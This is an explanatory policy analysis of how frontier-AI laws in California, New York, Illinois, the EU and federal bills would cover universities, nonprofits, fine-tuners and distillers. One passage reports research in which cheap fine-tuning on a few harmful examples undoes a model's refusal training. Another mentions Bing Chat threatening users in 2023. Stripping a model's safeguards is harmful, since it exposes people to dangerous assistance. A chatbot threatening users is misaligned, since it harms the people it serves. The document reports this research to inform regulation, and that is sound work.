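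This may partly explain why no university or state institute was recognisable among the signatories in September 2026. The case for signing would be stronger for a developer that crossed 10^25 FLOP. The code explains in detail how to assess systemic risks and gives deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, which range from two to fifteen days depending on the type of incident. A small team would probably find it easier to follow those instructions than to persuade the Commission that its own method was adequate.

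### Changes and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but barely changed the rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028. It left the 10^25 threshold, the open-source exemption and the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission can still adjust the threshold without new legislation.

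The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU, because legislators considered that power unnecessary for codes with limited legal effect. The Commission therefore can't use this route to extend the Code of Practice to universities and other developers that haven't signed it.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, it opened a complaints channel for companies that build on these models (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). A start-up using a university's model could complain that the university had not published a training summary or provided required documentation. Complaints through this channel can't be anonymous, but people who work with a provider, including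 researchers at a university, may be able to use a separate whistleblower tool.

The Commission has promised a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", with informal contact while a model is still in training. It also promised particular consideration for developers that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025 but were already planning one then and expected difficulties. A noncommercial developer will most likely be in this position when it first crosses 10^25 FLOP, but the promise was meant to ease the start of the new rules and may no longer apply by then.

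## Fine-tuning or distilling another developer's model

Many academic groups never train a large model from scratch but adapt a company's open-weight model to a field such as medicine or to a neglected language, then publish the result. A group that does this almost certainly has no duties as a developer in California, New York or the EU, even if the original model is one of the largest in the world. The wording of Illinois's law leaves more doubt.

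Suppose a university group fine-tunes a company's model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The company used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train the original, and the group uses 10^22 FLOP, which adds 0.005% to the model's compute. At the rental price and chip speed assumed earlier, the company's run cost about $280 million and the group's costs about $14,000. If the model has 400 billion active parameters, the group can train it on about 4 billion more tokens.

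### Whose compute the state laws count

All three states add up the compute used to train and adapt a model. In California's law, as AGORA reproduces it, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The total for the group's model is therefore just over 2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model.

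However, California imposes duties only on a person who has "used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the New York State Senate put the same words in the amended RAISE Act. The group has used one ten-thousandth of that amount, so neither law covers it.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, leans the other way, writing that the statute "seems to say yes" on whether a fine-tuner must include the original model's compute. Curl warns that Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, might technically become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. That reading fits the definition of a frontier model, but Curl does not discuss the words "used, or intends to use". If everyone who fine-tuned a frontier model were a frontier developer, those words would have no effect, and courts usually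 avoid such readings.

A regulator could reply that a fine-tuner "uses" the original training run by building on it, but this stretches the word's meaning, since the original developer ran the chips. It also conflicts with the aims of the yearly review of SB 53's definitions, which must aim for tests that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A fine-tuner may not know how much compute went into the original model. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose the figure for Qwen.

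The Illinois General Assembly's text omits the clause about what the person has used and refers only to "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This could mean that the person's own training must exceed 10^26 operations, in which case the group is not covered. It could also mean that only the model's total operations count, in which case anyone who trains the model further becomes a frontier developer.

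Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions as closely tracking those of California and New York, which favours the first reading. But Illinois legislated last and could have copied the longer wording. The difference matters most to a rich private university. On the second reading, Northwestern would need a yearly audit because one laboratory had spent $14,000, a result that a court would probably try to avoid.

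If the group isn't a frontier developer, it is unclear who is responsible for the adapted model. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The newsletter post *More on SB 53* raises the question of whether the original developer must publish one when a third party makes the changes, since the developer may not know about them and the third party may be anonymous. The developer seems not to have to, because the duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a version itself. In that case, nobody has to publish a report on the group's version. The duty to report incidents is less clear. The original developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", and the law does not specify whether a copy that a university has retrained still counts as the developer's.

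A company and a later fine-tuner could together exceed 10^26 operations without California or New York law covering either of them. The same could happen when partners share a training run.

### The one-third rule in the EU

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. For the company's model, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 6,700 times what the group used. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

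The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed amount because the same change requires more compute on a larger model. Training on a billion extra tokens takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times as many parameters.

If the group can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model
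- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model

The group is below both figures, though it has used almost a third of the second. For a very large model, the fallback is much stricter than the normal rule. A university that used 10^25 FLOP to adapt the company's model would be a provider only if it did not know how much compute the original training took. This should seldom matter for open-weight models, because training compute can be estimated from the parameter count, which is public, and the number of training tokens, which often is too.

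The rule exempts even some large projects. The extra training behind Apertus 1.5 used between an eighth and a quarter as much compute as the original training, depending on the estimate. If an outside university had done that work, it would not have become a provider. The Swiss team remains responsible because it made the original model.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has provider duties only for its own changes, such as documenting them and summarising the new training data. But if the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the modifier has the full set of systemic-risk duties.

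When a group fine-tunes a model through a company's online service without holding the weights, the company may count as the modifier, because the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor.

The one-third figure is a poor guide to whether a modification changes a model's systemic risk, which is part of the Commission's own test. Removing a model's safeguards can change that risk and takes very little compute. The figure is indicative under the guidelines, so the Commission could in theory treat a modification that uses much less compute as significant, but its FAQ suggests that it does not plan to.

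### SB 1047's $10 million rule

California's vetoed SB 1047 was clearer about who was responsible. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model, and the fine-tuner would have had to meet the duties for it. Below that level, the original developer would have remained responsible, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *Guide to SB 1047*. The company in the example would therefore have had to consider what groups like this one might do with its model.

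Legislators changed this rule several times. An early amendment, quoted in Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, set the threshold at 25% of the original model's compute. A later version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, replaced the percentage with 3 × 10^25 operations, and the final bill added the $10 million threshold. At the assumed rental price, $10 million pays for only about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the compute threshold would have been harder to reach.

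The table shows how much compute it would take for the group to become responsible for its version of the company's model.

| Rule | Compute spent on the adaptation | Multiple of the group's 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, early amendment | more than 5 × 10^25 | 5,000 |
| SB 1047, final bill | 3 × 10^25, costing more than $10 million | 3,000 |
| California and New York | more than 10^26 | 10,000 |
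| Illinois | more than 10^26, or possibly any amount | 10,000, or already covered |
| EU, original compute known | more than 6.7 × 10^25 | 6,700 |
| EU, original compute unknown | more than 3.3 × 10^24 | 330 |

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower share, counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derived this from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. They considered a 2% fall in error the smallest improvement a test could reliably detect, and achieving it requires about 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). For the company's model, 15% is 3 × 10^25 operations, the same as in SB 1047. The calculation assumes that the extra compute goes into general training, so it doesn't measure what a small, carefully chosen set of examples can do.

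### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The student has its own weights and may have a completely different design. For example, a university could use a company's model to solve thousands of problems and then train a small model on the written solutions.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Another distilled model, MiniMA, used a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a version of Llama 2. Pistillo and Villalobos advised regulators to allow for up to a tenfold reduction, though a distilled model may not be as good as its teacher.

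Of the three states, only New York's legislature passed a rule on distillation. According to the New York State Senate, the bill as introduced in 2025 counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from another frontier model, was smaller than that model, and had "similar or equivalent capabilities". The version passed in June covered only distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, or about 3.6 × 10^24 operations at the assumed compute price.

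This clause would not have affected the university group. Its $14,000 was far below the cost test, and the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. The clause was aimed at a company that had already paid for a huge teacher model and wanted to release a cheaper student model. The final definition leaves out distilled models (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

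None of the state laws currently mentions distillation. A regulator could call it a "material modification" of the teacher, but the teacher's weights don't change, so the student's compute count probably starts from zero. Curl sees a loophole, because a company could train a large teacher and release only a student with similar abilities. The company would still be a frontier developer for having trained the teacher, but it would not have to publish a report when it released the student. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute as well.

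The EU already does something like this when a company distills its own model. The Commission treats distillation by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle, and its guidelines also count the compute used to make the original when assessing distilled variants, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the same rule applied to outsiders, a small model that a university distilled from the company's model would inherit 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the Commission would presume that it posed systemic risk. The Commission probably does not intend this, because the guidelines say that different considerations apply when another organisation modifies a model.

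### What a small amount of compute can change

Fine-tuning sometimes takes less than 0.01% of the compute used in the original training. Pistillo and Villalobos concluded from studies published mostly in 2023 or earlier that fine-tuning rarely gives a model new general abilities, though it can greatly improve narrow ones such as mathematics. They noted an exception in which a different training method drastically improved a model's results using between 0.1% and 1% of the original compute.

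Later work achieved large gains with much less compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning distilled from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or roughly 10^19 operations, a thousandth of the university group's compute budget. This training, combined with a simple way of making the model reason for longer, raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from about 27% to 57%. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason in its original training and that the examples only brought this out. If so, the compute used in the original training remains a reasonable guide to what an adapted model might do, but the compute used to adapt it is not.

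Changing a model's safeguards costs even less. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could undo much of a commercial model's training to refuse dangerous requests, for less than a dollar. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the refusals, though less severely. An academic group could therefore publish a less safe model without meaning to, and no law discussed here would require it to check for this.

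Developers can make some dangerous abilities harder to restore. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project involving EleutherAI, removed texts relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. However, the group in the example could use about 14 times as many tokens, and a larger model might learn faster.

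To catch changes that take so little compute, a threshold on the fine-tuner's own compute would have to be so low that it also covered a vast number of harmless projects. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission's research centre, found that the link between initial training compute and ability had weakened, and that frequent updates made it hard to tell new models from modified ones. They recommended using compute thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

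A safety duty is more practical at the first release of the weights, when the original developer can still test what its model might do after someone retrains it. But if a nonprofit with little revenue released the original model, the state laws would not require either the nonprofit or the people who adapted the model to assess the risk.

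## Proposals to cover developers with large resources and little revenue

In California, New York and Illinois, a nonprofit can train a frontier model without being required to have a safety framework, as long as its revenue never exceeds $500 million. Some proposals would instead base coverage on research spending, model capabilities, or training compute alone. Most of the spending-based proposals would still not cover a developer whose computing is donated.

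Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million a year in revenue, and a cloud company that has no control over it donates $300 million of compute for a single model. At the rental price and chip speed assumed earlier, the donation covers 150 million chip-hours, or about 2.2 × 10^26 operations. At the pace of the Apertus run, including overheads, it covers about 1.1 × 10^26. Either amount would produce a frontier model. All three states would put the nonprofit in the lower tier even if the gift counted as revenue, because the total would be only $320 million. Under New York's abandoned spending test, the nonprofit would have had the full set of duties.

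### Thresholds based on spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should focus more on the organisations that develop advanced AI than on particular models or uses. They think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a pill doesn't become riskier after it ships, but they regulate banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product dangerous. Some of the dangers the paper lists, such as a foreign government stealing an unpublished training method, don't come from any one model.

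Proponents of a spending threshold base much of their case against compute thresholds on OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. The model gives better answers when it has more time to reason, so part of its ability comes from compute used after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An organisation's spending changes more slowly than its models do, so legislators would not have to revise a spending threshold as often as a compute threshold.

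The paper's sample wording covers any "individual or entity", not only companies, that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Counting planned spending also closes a gap in SB 53, because a nonprofit founded in January with a $2 billion gift could be covered in its first year. But the nonprofit in the example falls far below $1 billion, and it has arguably not "spent" the donated $300 million. At the assumed prices, $1 billion buys about 7.2 × 10^26 operations, so a developer could train a model with seven times the state laws' compute threshold without being covered by the sample wording.

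The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention a hybrid rule that would cover any developer that has trained a model with 10^26 operations or at least $100 million of compute, including the nonprofit. They call this kind of law a possible intermediate step, though it brings back some of the problems they see in compute thresholds.

Anthropic has made two proposals with a spending test. One of them, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), gives two alternative cutoffs as examples: about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California legislators took their first revenue figure from this proposal. The Assembly committee added the revenue test to SB 53 but left out the spending test, which could have covered a rich developer with nothing to sell. Capital spending would include the cost of building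 a supercomputer, so a state institute might meet that test. The nonprofit in the example would meet neither test.

Anthropic (2026) set out a fuller framework in June, mainly for federal law. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The nonprofit would again have no duties. Most private universities would have none either, because tuition and hospital fees are not revenue from AI. Stanford would be a large frontier developer under SB 53 if it trained a frontier model, but this framework would cover it only if it also spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

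### Federal bills

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has the simplest coverage rule. It applies to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It has no revenue or spending test, so the nonprofit would be covered as soon as it took steps to start training.

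The nonprofit would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. It could not release the model, openly or otherwise, until it had complied. The bill doesn't make release depend on the test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that the department considered dangerous. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, which would use up the nonprofit's yearly revenue within 20 days.

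The bill could affect universities in ways the state laws don't. It covers any AI system above the compute threshold, including one that only forecasts the weather, while the state laws cover only general models. The bill also doesn't define "substantially modifies", so it might cover the academic group that fine-tuned a company's frontier model for $14,000. A 2026 bill from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes an evaluation programme with the same name.

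Two proposals in the House of Representatives would impose fewer duties on the nonprofit. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It resembles the state laws, but even its lower tier covers only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The nonprofit, with $20 million in revenue, would have none of a frontier developer's duties. If donated compute counted as revenue, its $320 million would put it in the lower tier.

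In July the same two representatives introduced a narrower bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has no revenue minimum for its lowest tier. The nonprofit would therefore be a frontier developer, but it would need a safety framework and a yearly audit only if it were a large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

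The nonprofit would meet the revenue test, because its revenue of $20 million a year comes to $60 million over three years. It would not meet the spending test. Even if the cloud company donated $300 million of compute every year and the nonprofit spent all its own income on AI, the three-year total would be $960 million. The bill also counts only amounts "paid or incurred", and the donor bore the cost of the compute.

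The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so a developer that spent $1 billion and sold nothing could avoid them if gifts didn't count as revenue. Anthropic's proposals would cover that developer because meeting either test is enough. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to developers of much cheaper models if better algorithms made those models dangerous.

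The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would ban AI systems based on their abilities. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, no person or entity could develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would also cover systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, which is a particular problem for open-weight models because anyone can modify them. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and organisations would face a "corporate death penalty".

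The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The sponsors' summary gives no compute figure for "advanced", but the pause would very likely stop a training run as large as the nonprofit's. The ban might affect smaller models too. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit. If so, a university could break the law with a model trained using far fewer than 10^26 operations. Cappelletti described the bill's chances in the Republican-controlled Congress as poor.

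### Thresholds based on measured capability

A narrower capability threshold could apply safety duties, rather than a ban, to models that do well on specific dangerous tasks, regardless of who paid for the compute. The law would cover a nonprofit's model if it gave novices expert-level help with a biological weapon. A model that did not do well on any of the dangerous tasks would be free of those duties, however large its training run.

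The result is harder to predict under Brundage and colleagues' definition, in which a frontier system is no more than a year behind the best. The nonprofit would have less than half the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model. Better methods might make up the difference, but nobody could be sure until the nonprofit's model was at least partly trained.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to capability thresholds because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and because such properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer would also have a reason not to look for them, since an academic team that published a worrying result would take on new duties it could have avoided by running no tests.

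The last problem is easier to solve if someone else chooses or runs the tests. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and update a definition based on capabilities. Anthropic also thinks a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls. For now, a law could use compute to decide who must test a model and the test results to decide what else the developer must do. The nonprofit would then have to pay for one evaluation before release and have further duties only if the evaluation found something serious.

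### California's yearly review of its definitions

SB 53 already includes a process that could lead California to change its revenue test. Section 22757.14 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators replaced that power with the department's recommendations. Any change therefore needs a new law.

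On its consultation page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology invited anyone to comment on each definition until the end of May 2026. In August, the State of California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature listed the department's first report as due but not yet filed, in an entry titled *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

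The department has to aim the upper tier at "well-resourced" frontier developers. A nonprofit with $300 million of compute has ample resources to train a model, though perhaps not to hire auditors. The department could recommend that a developer count as a large frontier developer if it has either $500 million in revenue or training compute above a set market value. If that value were $250 million, for example, the nonprofit would qualify.

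Section 22757.14, as AGORA reproduces it, lists what the department must consider, and a test based on the market value of compute does fairly well on most points:

- **Early answers.** Developers should be able to tell before training whether the law covers them. The nonprofit would know the size of its donation by then.
- **Simplicity.** Multiplying chip-hours by a published price is easier than adding up a year's research spending, though the state would have to choose the price.
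- **Outside checks.** The cloud company could confirm how much computing it had donated, which the nonprofit's tax return would not show.
- **Consistency with federal law.** The department must follow a federal definition if Congress adopts one and it fits SB 53's purposes. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer would leave the nonprofit out.

The review could also reduce coverage. The department has to aim the definition of a frontier developer at those "themselves at the frontier", so a nonprofit that passed 10^26 operations two years after the leading companies might not qualify. Curl, in Lawfare, advises counting a model's cumulative compute but restricting "frontier developer" to certain companies. This is meant to exclude businesses that only adapt models, but the word "companies" might also exclude nonprofits if it ended up in the statute.

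The table shows how each rule would treat the nonprofit.

| Rule | What decides coverage | Result for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Basic duties only |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, sample wording | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Not covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, hybrid rule | One model with 10^26 operations or $100 million of compute | Covered |
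| Anthropic, 2025 | Examples of $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Not covered |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research | Not covered |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | Covered |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | Not covered, unless donated compute is revenue |
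| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties based on revenue and spending | Lowest tier |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | What the model can do, plus a pause on advanced development | Pause very likely applies |
| Capability threshold | Test results | Depends on the model |

### The case for leaving noncommercial developers out

Academics who opposed SB 1047 feared that safety duties would hold back research. That concern is strongest for rules that apply before or during training. For example, the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could stop a university from training a large model just to study it. Duties that begin at release interfere much less with research, and the EU's AI Act exempts research on unreleased models.

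Some rules can also help researchers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments should start with rules that produce evidence about AI's risks. Its example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the failure. A duty to disclose such failures would give academics more to study, and universities would find it hard to argue that the duty should apply to companies but not to universities.

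Compliance costs are a more practical problem. If the nonprofit needed five specialists, at $300,000 a year each, to write a framework, test the model and deal with auditors, they would cost $1.5 million a year. That is 7.5% of its revenue but only 0.5% of the value of its compute. A donor willing to give $300 million of compute could reasonably add $1.5 million in cash. Governments could also help. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would have the Department of Energy run the tests, and Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding for independent evaluators. These solutions work well for a project of this size, but would work much less well if the threshold were low enough to cover dozens of small laboratories.

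A related argument is that regulators should focus their limited time and expertise on the biggest companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this one of the main reasons for a high spending threshold. But no noncommercial developer is known to have passed 10^26 operations, so covering any that do would add almost nothing to a regulator's work for now.

Developers of fully open models, such as Apertus, already publish more than the basic duties require, which is a good reason not to make them write the same information twice. SB 53 avoids this duplication by accepting model cards.

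Openness is a weaker reason to exempt these developers from assessing risk. A developer can publish all its training data without checking whether its model helps with weapons, and by the time outsiders find a problem in published weights, it is too late. A nonprofit also doesn't have to be open. The one in the example could keep its data and weights secret and still have only the basic duties.

### The case for covering them

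One argument for covering noncommercial developers is that a model can do the same damage whoever trained it. The best counterargument is that noncommercial models have so far been well behind the leading ones, so a criminal who can download a stronger model from a company gains little from a university's. This is convincing for today's models, but it would not apply to a nonprofit that released the world's strongest open-weight model.

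The lack of any known catastrophe from a noncommercial model is weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that this record contributed to engineers neglecting warnings.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concentrate on large companies for a different reason. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one company's system, an attack on it could disrupt much of the economy. A nonprofit that only publishes weights doesn't run such a system, which justifies lighter duties on internal management and continuous monitoring, but not an exemption from testing a model before release.

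Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake at release is permanent. Noncommercial developers could reply that this is equally true of companies' open-weight models, and that the law should regulate open release instead of singling them out. That is a fair point, but it supports covering nonprofits and companies alike. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities spread widely, society will have to protect critical infrastructure anyway, and advanced AI will probably help. Stronger defences would make a bad release less harmful, but they take time to build, which is a reason to test a model before release.

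An exemption might also encourage companies to move training into nonprofits. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that American law has long dealt with this kind of evasion. Courts can disregard a sham company, and banking and labour law treat organisations under common control as one. So few developers work at the frontier that blatant evasion would be easy to spot.

These methods work when the company controls the nonprofit, but in the example it doesn't. The cloud company could donate the compute, let the nonprofit train and publish the model, and then build products on the published weights like anyone else. It would get a frontier model without training one or triggering SB 53's affiliate rule. Without control, the nonprofit might train something the company didn't want, and competitors would get the weights too, but a company that mainly sells computing might accept those drawbacks.

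The affiliate rule in the FRONTIER Act may be even weaker. Read literally, it covers only control "through an intermediary", so a company that controlled a nonprofit directly might not be its affiliate. This is probably a drafting mistake that a court might correct. Counting donated compute at market price would deal with both problems, because the nonprofit's duties would no longer depend on who controlled it.

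### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have preempted the three frontier AI laws, but members have tried more than once. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a broad moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The Great American AI Act draft is narrower. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate how people distribute and use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could displace all three states' laws. The Future of Privacy Forum also expects the draft to affect those laws most, but warns that development and deployment are hard to separate. For instance, SB 53 requires a basic transparency report when a developer deploys a model, so California could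 argue that this requirement would survive.

Under the draft, the nonprofit in the example would lose any state duties that count as regulating development, and it would have no federal duties as a frontier developer because its revenue is less than $50 million. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

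The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the July bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and even then would limit it to the specific subjects that law covers. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a Fortune opinion article, warns that the dispute over preemption could hinder federal legislation.

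Even without federal preemption, SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own.

### Developers abroad

A law is hard to enforce against a developer with no staff, property or customers in the country. A company that sells access to its model usually has local customers, and a court may be able to seize their payments. A foreign nonprofit that gives its model away has no such income. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would fine it at least $1 million a day, but the government would have little chance of collecting the money. If the developer is a state institute, sovereign immunity may prevent a lawsuit.

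Authorities could put pressure on companies within their jurisdiction. For example, an American court could order Hugging Face to take down a foreign model, which would slow its spread but leave copies elsewhere. Acting earlier would work better. If an American cloud company supplied the compute, the government could require it to check that the recipient had a plan for assessing risks. This would need an additional provision, because the coverage rules in the proposals above apply to developers, not to those who donate compute to them.

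The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek export controls and international agreements against superintelligence. Chip export controls could limit future training runs abroad, but Switzerland and Germany already have thousands of advanced chips in public supercomputers. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that restrictions on possessing or using powerful models could work for long without close cooperation between governments, and worry about the effect on personal liberty.

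Foreign releases also weaken the case for strict duties at home, since American nonprofits would bear compliance costs that their foreign counterparts could ignore. American companies face the same disadvantage, though, and a domestic rule would still reduce the risk from domestic models. An institute that trains on its own country's machines and publishes on its own website, as Shanghai AI Laboratory could, doesn't depend on an American company for either step, so the rules would have to come from its own government.
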